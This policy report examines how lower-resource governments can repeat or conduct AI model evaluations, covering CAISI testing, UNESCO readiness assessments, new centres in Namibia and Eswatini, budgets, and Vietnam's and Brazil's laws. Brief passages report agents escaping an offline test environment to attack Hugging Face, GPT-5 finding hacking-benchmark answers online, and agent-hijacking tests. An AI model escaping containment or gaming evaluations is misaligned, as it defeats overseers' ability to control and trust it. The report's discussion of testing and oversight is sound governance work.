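In practice, an outsider can repeat only part of the work behind such tests. Still, anyone who doubts a result can download the model's weights and check that part, which gives CAISI a reason to be careful. This protection doesn't exist for closed models, whose weights aren't public.

The first obstacle is that some of the test material is not public. CAISI publishes scores, settings and descriptions, and several of its benchmarks are public, including the one on browser flaws. It also runs its tests with Inspect, which is free. But the GLM-5.2 report does not include its code or logs, and the hijacking test, the safeguard questions and the software-rewriting task are private. There is good reason for this, because developers could train their models on published questions, but outsiders must then take some of the most politically sensitive results on trust.

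As a compromise, CAISI could share its private tests in confidence with a few institutes in countries outside the rivalry, much as WHO shares assessments with national regulators. The institutes could then run the tests themselves without publishing the questions. There is little sign that the US government is moving toward this. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier AI in 2026 but is not releasing it publicly.

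The second obstacle is access to the American models. A state can download R1-0528 and measure how often attackers hijack it, but checking the claim that it is 12 times worse than American models also requires testing those models. OpenAI and Anthropic can change or withdraw their closed models, and outsiders cannot switch off the filters as CAISI did. A state can therefore confirm a Chinese model's weakness more easily than an American model's advantage.

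Large models also cost a lot to run. In the network attack, each of Kimi K3's ten attempts could use up to 100 million tokens, or a billion in all. At the speed and rental price assumed for a model of K3's size in the ministry's example, a billion tokens would take about 139 hours and cost about $24,000. The actual time and cost could be much lower, because agents spend many tokens rereading earlier text, which chips process faster. Repeating the hijacking tests on a small model would be far cheaper. NIST describes how CAISI ran earlier hijacking tests with AgentDojo, a free package from ETH Zurich that simulates email, travel booking and banking.

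Anyone repeating a hacking test also needs a secure, isolated network. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an offline test environment during a hacking benchmark and attacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Internet access can also spoil the results. NIST reports that GPT-5 solved three of 40 hacking challenges by finding the answers online, so testers have to block internet access or read the logs.

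A small team can still make a useful check by rerunning one public benchmark on its own copy of the model, as CAISI did with two of Z.ai's scores. If the result matches CAISI's, the ministry knows that its file and settings are close to the ones CAISI tested, though this does not verify CAISI's private results. It can then spend the rest of its budget on questions that no foreign government has asked. If the result doesn't match, the engineers should first look for a different prompt or a compressed copy, which are more likely causes than dishonesty.

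## National AI readiness assessments, new testing centres and legal powers

A government that wants to repeat foreign tests of AI models, or run its own, needs an office to do the work and the authority to act on the results. More than 70 governments have begun working with UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, to assess their readiness for AI. A few have since opened centres that might test models.

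### UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology

UNESCO's 193 member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in November 2021. Governments use a UNESCO questionnaire, the *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023), to find out how prepared they are to carry it out. An independent consultant or research organisation collects the answers, with help from a national team of officials, academics, civil society groups and companies. The result is a published report and a roadmap. UNESCO gives countries no overall score or ranking. Unlike in the Joint External Evaluation, no foreign team checks the answers on site.

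Governments can therefore play a large part in assessing themselves. UNESCO produced India's report with the law firm Ikigai Law and the IndiaAI Mission, the government programme that promotes AI. They consulted more than 600 people, according to Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India's progress and gaps in ethical AI* (2026).

The questionnaire covers five areas, which UNESCO calls dimensions.

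| Dimension | Examples of what UNESCO asks about | Closest question to testing a model |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | AI strategy, data protection, procurement, freedom of information | Can regulators or courts request information about an AI system's inner workings? |
| Social and cultural | Internet use by men and women, trust in technology, environmental policy | Do data exist for training AI in all official languages? |
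| Scientific and educational | Research spending, publications, university courses | How many AI researchers work in universities? |
| Economic | Job vacancies, companies' spending on AI | What share of employees are data scientists? |
| Technical | Electricity, internet speed, data centres | Does the country take part in setting AI standards? |

None of the questions covers whether a public body can test a model. This is surprising, because UNESCO's own definition of capacity includes the ability to assess AI systems. UNESCO asks whether the national strategy requires an impact assessment before deployment in certain fields, and whether officials need special approval to buy AI. But a ministry can complete an impact assessment without testing the model. A country could have a strategy, several data centres and dozens of doctoral students, but nobody who has measured how often a government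 chatbot is wrong.

UNESCO encourages national teams to add details it has not requested, so they can fill this gap without waiting for a new edition. They could ask each ministry which models it uses, who last tested them and in which languages, and what changed as a result. The answers would be more useful to a future testing office than UNESCO's indicator for the number of Kaggle grandmasters (top competitors on a data science website) per head.

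According to UNESCO (2025), more than 70 countries were using the methodology by November 2025, though some had not finished their assessments. Donors pay for many of these assessments. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation has supported them in 15 countries, Japan in 24 and the European Commission in 18, for a total of 57 countries if the lists do not overlap.

The reports do find practical problems. In Kenya, most of the nine data centres were in Nairobi. In Senegal, farming and environmental tools trained on data from French-speaking urban areas worked poorly in rural areas and in local languages. Testing with rural users before launch could have revealed this, which is a reason to ask who carries out such tests.

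### Namibia's assessment and its new institute

A Namibian government task force recommended a national AI institute in 2022. UNESCO's AI readiness assessment was under way by April 2024 (Kadhila, 2024, *UNESCO AI Readiness Assessment underway in Namibia*), and the country launched the report in August 2025. *Namibia lacks policy, infrastructure to be AI-ready* (Van der Walt) lists four persistent problems: no formal rules for AI, too little expertise, gaps in infrastructure and low public awareness. The Namibian Broadcasting Corporation adds that the country had no laws on buying AI.

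On 23 September 2026 the National Commission on Research, Science and Technology opened a National Artificial Intelligence Institute. Whitehead (2026), in *Namibia Opens National AI Institute Built Around Four Gaps*, reports that the institute is structured around four gaps identified in the assessment. These are probably the same four problems.

One critic, in The Namibian's *Why Namibia's AI future won't be found in a report*, objected that the assessment mostly repeated the task force's recommendations. That is a fair description of its call for an institute, which had been proposed about three years earlier. But the institute opened 13 months after the report came out, and the assessment may have helped to revive the idea. The national development plan for 2025–2031, which also called for an AI research centre, may have helped too.

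*Building artificial intelligence readiness through coordination and collaboration* (Peters, Hamukoshi and Van Rooyen, 2026) reports that the task force wanted an institute that would coordinate research, encourage the use of AI, support new businesses and recruit experts. This original design had little to do with testing, but the UNESCO report went further and called for "rigorous testing of AI systems used in critical infrastructure", as van der Walt notes. The institute could use that recommendation to justify hiring testers.

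Namibia would have to find people who can run AI evaluations. The Namibia University of Science and Technology has started the country's first bachelor's degree in AI, with support from the central bank, but its graduates will need experience before they can do this work. Testers would also need to cover tools that work offline, because about a third of Namibia's schools had no internet connection in 2023.

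The Commission has several roles that could conflict. It awards research grants, leads work on the national AI strategy and regulates biosafety and biotechnology, which in Namibia mainly means controlling genetically modified organisms. Combining these roles saves money in a country of three million people, and staff who license modified crops already know how to review a risk assessment. But an organisation that promotes AI nationally may be reluctant to fail an AI product it has funded. A testing team would be more credible if it could publish its results without approval from the officials who award the grants.

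### Eswatini's centre

Eswatini, a country of about 1.2 million people, put its AI safety centre inside its national standards body, the Eswatini Standards Authority (ESWASA). ESWASA and AICE Africa launched the AI Safety and Standards Centre of Excellence in Mbabane on 27 October 2026. ESWASA provides leadership, standards expertise and national coordination, and AICE Africa provides technical work and training. The table is based on allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre* (2026).

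| Part of the centre | Position at the launch |
|---|---|
| Partnership between ESWASA and AICE Africa | In place |
| Changes to ESWASA's own operations | First task |
| EswasaOne, an AI platform for standards, certification and inspection work | In development |
| Training for auditors, regulators and technical staff | Planned |
| Laboratory to test AI systems in local conditions | Proposed |
| Certification of AI systems | Under consideration; needs proven methods, qualified staff and accreditation |
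| Regional summit in Mbabane | Planned for July 2027 |

The centre therefore could not yet test or certify a model when it opened. Its partners said so openly, and the order they chose is sensible, because a certificate from an office without a proven method could give a ministry false confidence. EswasaOne could also be a good first test case, because ESWASA will own the system, know what its answers should be and have the power to switch it off.

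A standards body has an advantage over a new institute because it already sends out inspectors, issues certificates and handles complaints, and it can charge for some of this work. But it may check management and neglect the model itself. The centre plans to use ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI systems, and ISO/IEC 23894, which gives guidance on AI risks. An auditor using ISO/IEC 42001 would check whether a hospital has assigned responsibilities, recorded risks and planned reviews. The hospital could pass and still run a chatbot that gives wrong doses in siSwati. Management audits of African medical laboratories have the same limitation, so outside bodies also send the laboratories samples with known contents to test.

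John Kamara, AICE Africa's chief executive, says the centre should reduce Africa's reliance on outsiders to evaluate AI. Local staff would at least control the design of the tests. Their independence will also depend on who pays for the laboratory and its chips, and allAfrica gives no budget for either.

### What governments spend

Few lower-resource states publish a separate budget for testing AI. The table shows Dias's figures divided by population. The figures are initial allocations for India and Brazil and 2025 budgets for the other two countries.

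| Country | Allocation | Per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| India | About $2 million | About $1.40 |
| Brazil | About $7 million | About $33 |
| United States | $82 million | About $240 |
| United Kingdom | $65 million | About $940 |

The British institute received more than 30 times as much as India's. The amounts are not strictly comparable, because an initial allocation may have to last several years. Salaries are also lower in India, although renting chips costs about the same in both countries.

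India chose to give safety a small share of its AI budget. In March 2024 the government approved about 104 billion rupees ($1.25 billion) for the IndiaAI Mission, including roughly 46 billion for computing power and 205 million, or about 0.2 per cent of the total, for safe and trusted AI. The AI Safety Institute that India announced in January 2025 works through universities and other partners, so it can use researchers whose salaries others already pay.

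Two million dollars is too little to study the largest models in depth. Renting 16 of the chips in the health ministry example for a year would use three quarters of that. But the ministry's test of its small assistant cost about $3,000 for marking and chips, not counting the engineers, so $2 million would cover those costs for more than 600 such tests. The budget a country needs depends mainly on whether it wants to study frontier models or check the services its own ministries run.

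### Sharing the work between countries

At the launch of the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI on 20 February 2026, Urvashi Aneja, founder of the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, pointed out that many countries will not have their own institute soon. Sharing is the obvious alternative, and several offers now exist.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who decides | What it has produced |
|---|---|---|---|
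| Global South network | Partly unclear; one founder has Canadian and British grants | Research and civil society groups | Five project plans at its launch |
| BRICS evaluation mechanism | Not settled in the proposal | BRICS governments | A South African proposal |
| United Nations | Voluntary donors, under the proposal for an AI fund | Member states; experts on the scientific panel | A scientific panel and a forum for governments |
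| Chinese capacity building | Mainly the Chinese government | Mainly the Chinese government | Training workshops |

The founders of the Global South AI Safety Research Network are Digital Futures Lab, the Centre for Responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, the Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa, ITS Rio in Brazil and the International Innovation Corps. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) describes their five projects: multilingual benchmarks, a classification of gender-related harms, procurement guidance, better evaluation methods, and tests of health information systems.

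Speakers at the launch explained why local knowledge matters. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation said that the phrase for a pregnant woman whose waters have broken can translate literally from local languages as "thrown away water". A health chatbot could fail to recognise this as an emergency. A shared collection of such phrases would save each ministry from having to discover them one by one, although every country would still need people who speak its languages. Chenai Chair, of the Masakhane African Language Hub, said that Africa has more than 2,000 documented languages and that Masakhane works on 50.

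The network's members are freer than a government institute to choose what they criticise, but they have less money and no legal power. Their sources of support could also affect their independence. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) names Canada's International Development Research Centre and the British Foreign Office as funders of its two main projects, and lists Google and Meta among its research partners. The network would be easier to trust if it published the terms of any support from a company whose models it tests.

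South Africa has made a more ambitious proposal. At the BRICS summit in New Delhi on 13 September 2026, President Cyril Ramaphosa called for an international mechanism for the independent scientific evaluation of AI. BRICS is a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. He also called for mandatory reporting of serious incidents, stronger safeguards for more capable systems, and investment in developing countries' own AI capacity, according to SAnews' *SA calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026). The title of Patel (2026), *Ramaphosa Backs China's Brics AI plan, warns against risks*, indicates that he also supported a Chinese AI plan for the group.

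A BRICS mechanism could draw on Chinese and Indian expertise, and its tests of American models would be a useful check on American tests of Chinese ones. But BRICS governments normally decide by consensus, so China could delay a damaging report on one of its own companies unless members agreed in advance that evaluators may publish without permission. A small African country outside the group would also need a right to see the results.

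The United Nations has so far done more to collect knowledge than to test models. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to review existing research and a Global Dialogue for governments to discuss AI policy. In February 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres called for a $3 billion fund to help developing countries with skills, data and computing power, more than twice what the Pandemic Fund has awarded in grants. Such a fund could pay for test laboratories, but applicants might prefer data centres, which are more visible to voters.

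China sponsored a General Assembly resolution on AI capacity building in July 2024, and that September it promised ten training programmes for developing countries by the end of 2025. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. Training from China could be especially useful to countries that run Qwen or Kimi, because Chinese engineers know those models best. But training or advice from the country that built a model, whether China or the United States, is not a substitute for testing the model independently.

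With so many initiatives, small governments may spend their few experts' time on meetings. Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras warned at the network's launch that several AI safety networks were starting at once and needed to coordinate. A less demanding form of cooperation would copy WHO's scheme for sending test samples to African laboratories. Every member would receive the same small set of models with planted faults, and the organisers would compare what each team found.

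### Four powers over the deployer

A shared test cannot protect the public if a ministry can ignore the results. The developer of an open-weight model may be outside a state's jurisdiction, but the deployer is subject to national law. Four legal powers matter most.

A government can refuse to pay AI suppliers unless they name the exact version of the model, allow independent tests, keep records and promise to fix faults. Aneja called procurement an important lever for countries in the Global South. But a ministry can download an open-weight model for free, so if these conditions apply only to purchases, an engineer could put a model into a clinic without triggering them. The conditions therefore have to cover any model that a public body uses, including free ones.

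Before the public relies on an application, the deployer must show that the finished version has been tested in the languages its users speak. The law can let a regulator set the number of questions and the pass mark according to the risk. It should state who may carry out the test, since a supplier that tests its own product has an interest in the result.

**Incident reporting.** A hospital whose chatbot recommends a dangerous dose must report it to a central office within a fixed time, so that the office can warn any other hospitals that use the same model. The duty has to fall on the deployer because the public may not realise that an AI system was involved. In a survey of 3,095 South Africans, the Global Center on AI Governance found that about two thirds had a very limited grasp of what "AI" means. Staff also need protection when they report, or they will hide their mistakes.

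A named authority must be able to order a deployer to switch off an AI service, within hours if necessary. The authority needs a register of where each model runs, because district offices may have made their own copies. The deployer must also keep a fallback, such as printed treatment guidelines, or officials will hesitate to order a suspension.

### Vietnam's law and its untested safeguards

Vietnam has enacted versions of several of these powers. Its National Assembly passed the Law on Artificial Intelligence on 10 December 2025, and the law took effect on 1 March 2026. It classifies AI systems as high, medium or low risk. It places many of the duties on the "provider", defined as whoever puts a system on the market or into use under its own name, even if another company developed the model.

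Under that definition, a hospital in Hue that downloads a Qwen model and offers patients an assistant under its own name would be both the provider and the deployer. It must classify the system's risk before launch and notify the Ministry of Science and Technology if the risk is medium or high. A high-risk system also needs a conformity assessment, which is a check against the legal requirements. A registered or recognised body must assess systems on a list that the prime minister issues. For other high-risk systems, the provider may do the assessment itself or hire such a body.

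The testing therefore falls either to the organisation that wants to launch the service or to a certification body. This spares the ministry from testing everything itself, but a provider that classifies its own system has a reason to choose a lower category. Governments' own reports on outbreak readiness have a similar weakness. The ministry can catch classifications that are too low only if it has staff who check a sample of them and can repeat some of the tests.

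After a serious incident, deployers and users must record and report it, and providers must fix, suspend or withdraw the system. The authorities can also demand suspension, withdrawal or a new assessment. These duties work well for open-weight models because they do not depend on the original developer. The rule on reclassification suits these models less well, because a deployer that changes a system in a way that raises the risk must reclassify it together with the provider, which may be difficult when the provider is a contractor who has since left.

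It is too early to judge the results, because services already running in March 2026 have until March 2027 to comply, and those in health, education and finance have until September 2027. Vietnam has about 100 million people and its own large technology companies, so it may attract several competing certification bodies, while Namibia or Eswatini would probably have to share one with their neighbours.

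### Brazil's bill

Brazil's Senate approved an AI bill (No. 2338 of 2023) in December 2024. At the end of 2025, the bill was still before the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, which can amend it.

The Brazilian Senate's text would ban some uses of AI and set stricter rules for high-risk ones, including some in health, policing, employment and access to public services. The developer or deployer of a high-risk system would have to assess its impact on people's rights. Deployers would also have to keep records and run reliability tests suited to the system's use. The data protection authority would coordinate industry regulators, so the health regulator could assess medical systems and the central bank could handle credit scoring.

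Companies and public bodies would have to report serious incidents. Regulators could suspend a system, temporarily or permanently, and fine a company up to 50 million reais (roughly $9 million) or 2 per cent of its revenue in Brazil for each violation. The organisations that build or use a system would again do much of the testing. Brazil's existing regulators know their industries better than a new AI office would, but each would need people who can read a test report. If the $7 million that Dias mentions had to support five regulators as well as an institute, none of them could hire many such people.

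### Lost investment, retaliation and a minimum rule

Governments have reason to fear retaliation if they regulate foreign technology companies. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on digital services, and Canada dropped the tax within days. The next month, the United States opened a trade investigation of Brazil that covered, among other complaints, its treatment of American digital companies in areas such as social media and electronic payments. The investigation did not concern Brazil's AI bill, but Brazilian legislators could hardly ignore the warning. A smaller country with fewer exports would find such pressure harder to resist.

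Developers can also withhold their models from a market. Meta's licence for Llama 4, an open-weight model, does not allow companies based in the European Union to build on it, and Meta had earlier blamed unpredictable European regulation for withholding similar models. A country of three million people has little bargaining power if even the EU, a market of 450 million, can lose access. Anyone can still copy the model files, but a ministry should not use them in breach of the licence.

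Both examples concern duties or costs that fall on the foreign company. A minimum rule could be much narrower, barring public bodies from using an AI system in a service that could seriously harm people until they have recorded a suitable test and named an official who can switch the system off. The rule would apply equally to American, Chinese and local models. It would place no duties on Meta or Alibaba, which makes retaliation harder to justify and gives a developer no reason to change its licence. A company could still complain if its product failed, so the ministry should be ready to publish its test method.

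Investors might object that tests delay sales and that small local companies can least afford them, which is a reasonable concern if every supplier has to pay for an outside audit. The state can reduce the burden by paying for the tests and exempting low-risk uses. Marking and chips would cost about $3,000 per service, or about $90,000 a year for 30 services. Engineers' salaries would be extra, and in a country with few engineers, their time would limit testing more than money would.

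Delay can also harm patients, since a nurse without the assistant may have nobody to ask. But a testing rule need not block a whole service. The health ministry in the worked example could launch in two languages and hold back the others. Without any rule, the official who wants a quick launch usually faces no consequences for a bad answer. Amir Banifatemi, who oversees responsible AI at the technology company Cognizant, said of companies at the network's launch that "there is no penalty of not being safe."

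The stronger objection is that a poor state may pass the rule and then fail to carry it out. When Uganda launched its health security plan, more than a fifth of the activities that researchers tracked had no funding. A testing rule without testers would be worse than no rule if officials signed forms to satisfy it, because the public would believe that the systems had been tested. Parliament could require each ministry to budget for testing in every AI project, so that projects without that money do not start.

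A rule for public bodies would not cover private hospitals, banks or schools. Many of these already need a licence from a health ministry, central bank or education authority, which could add the same conditions when it renews the licence.
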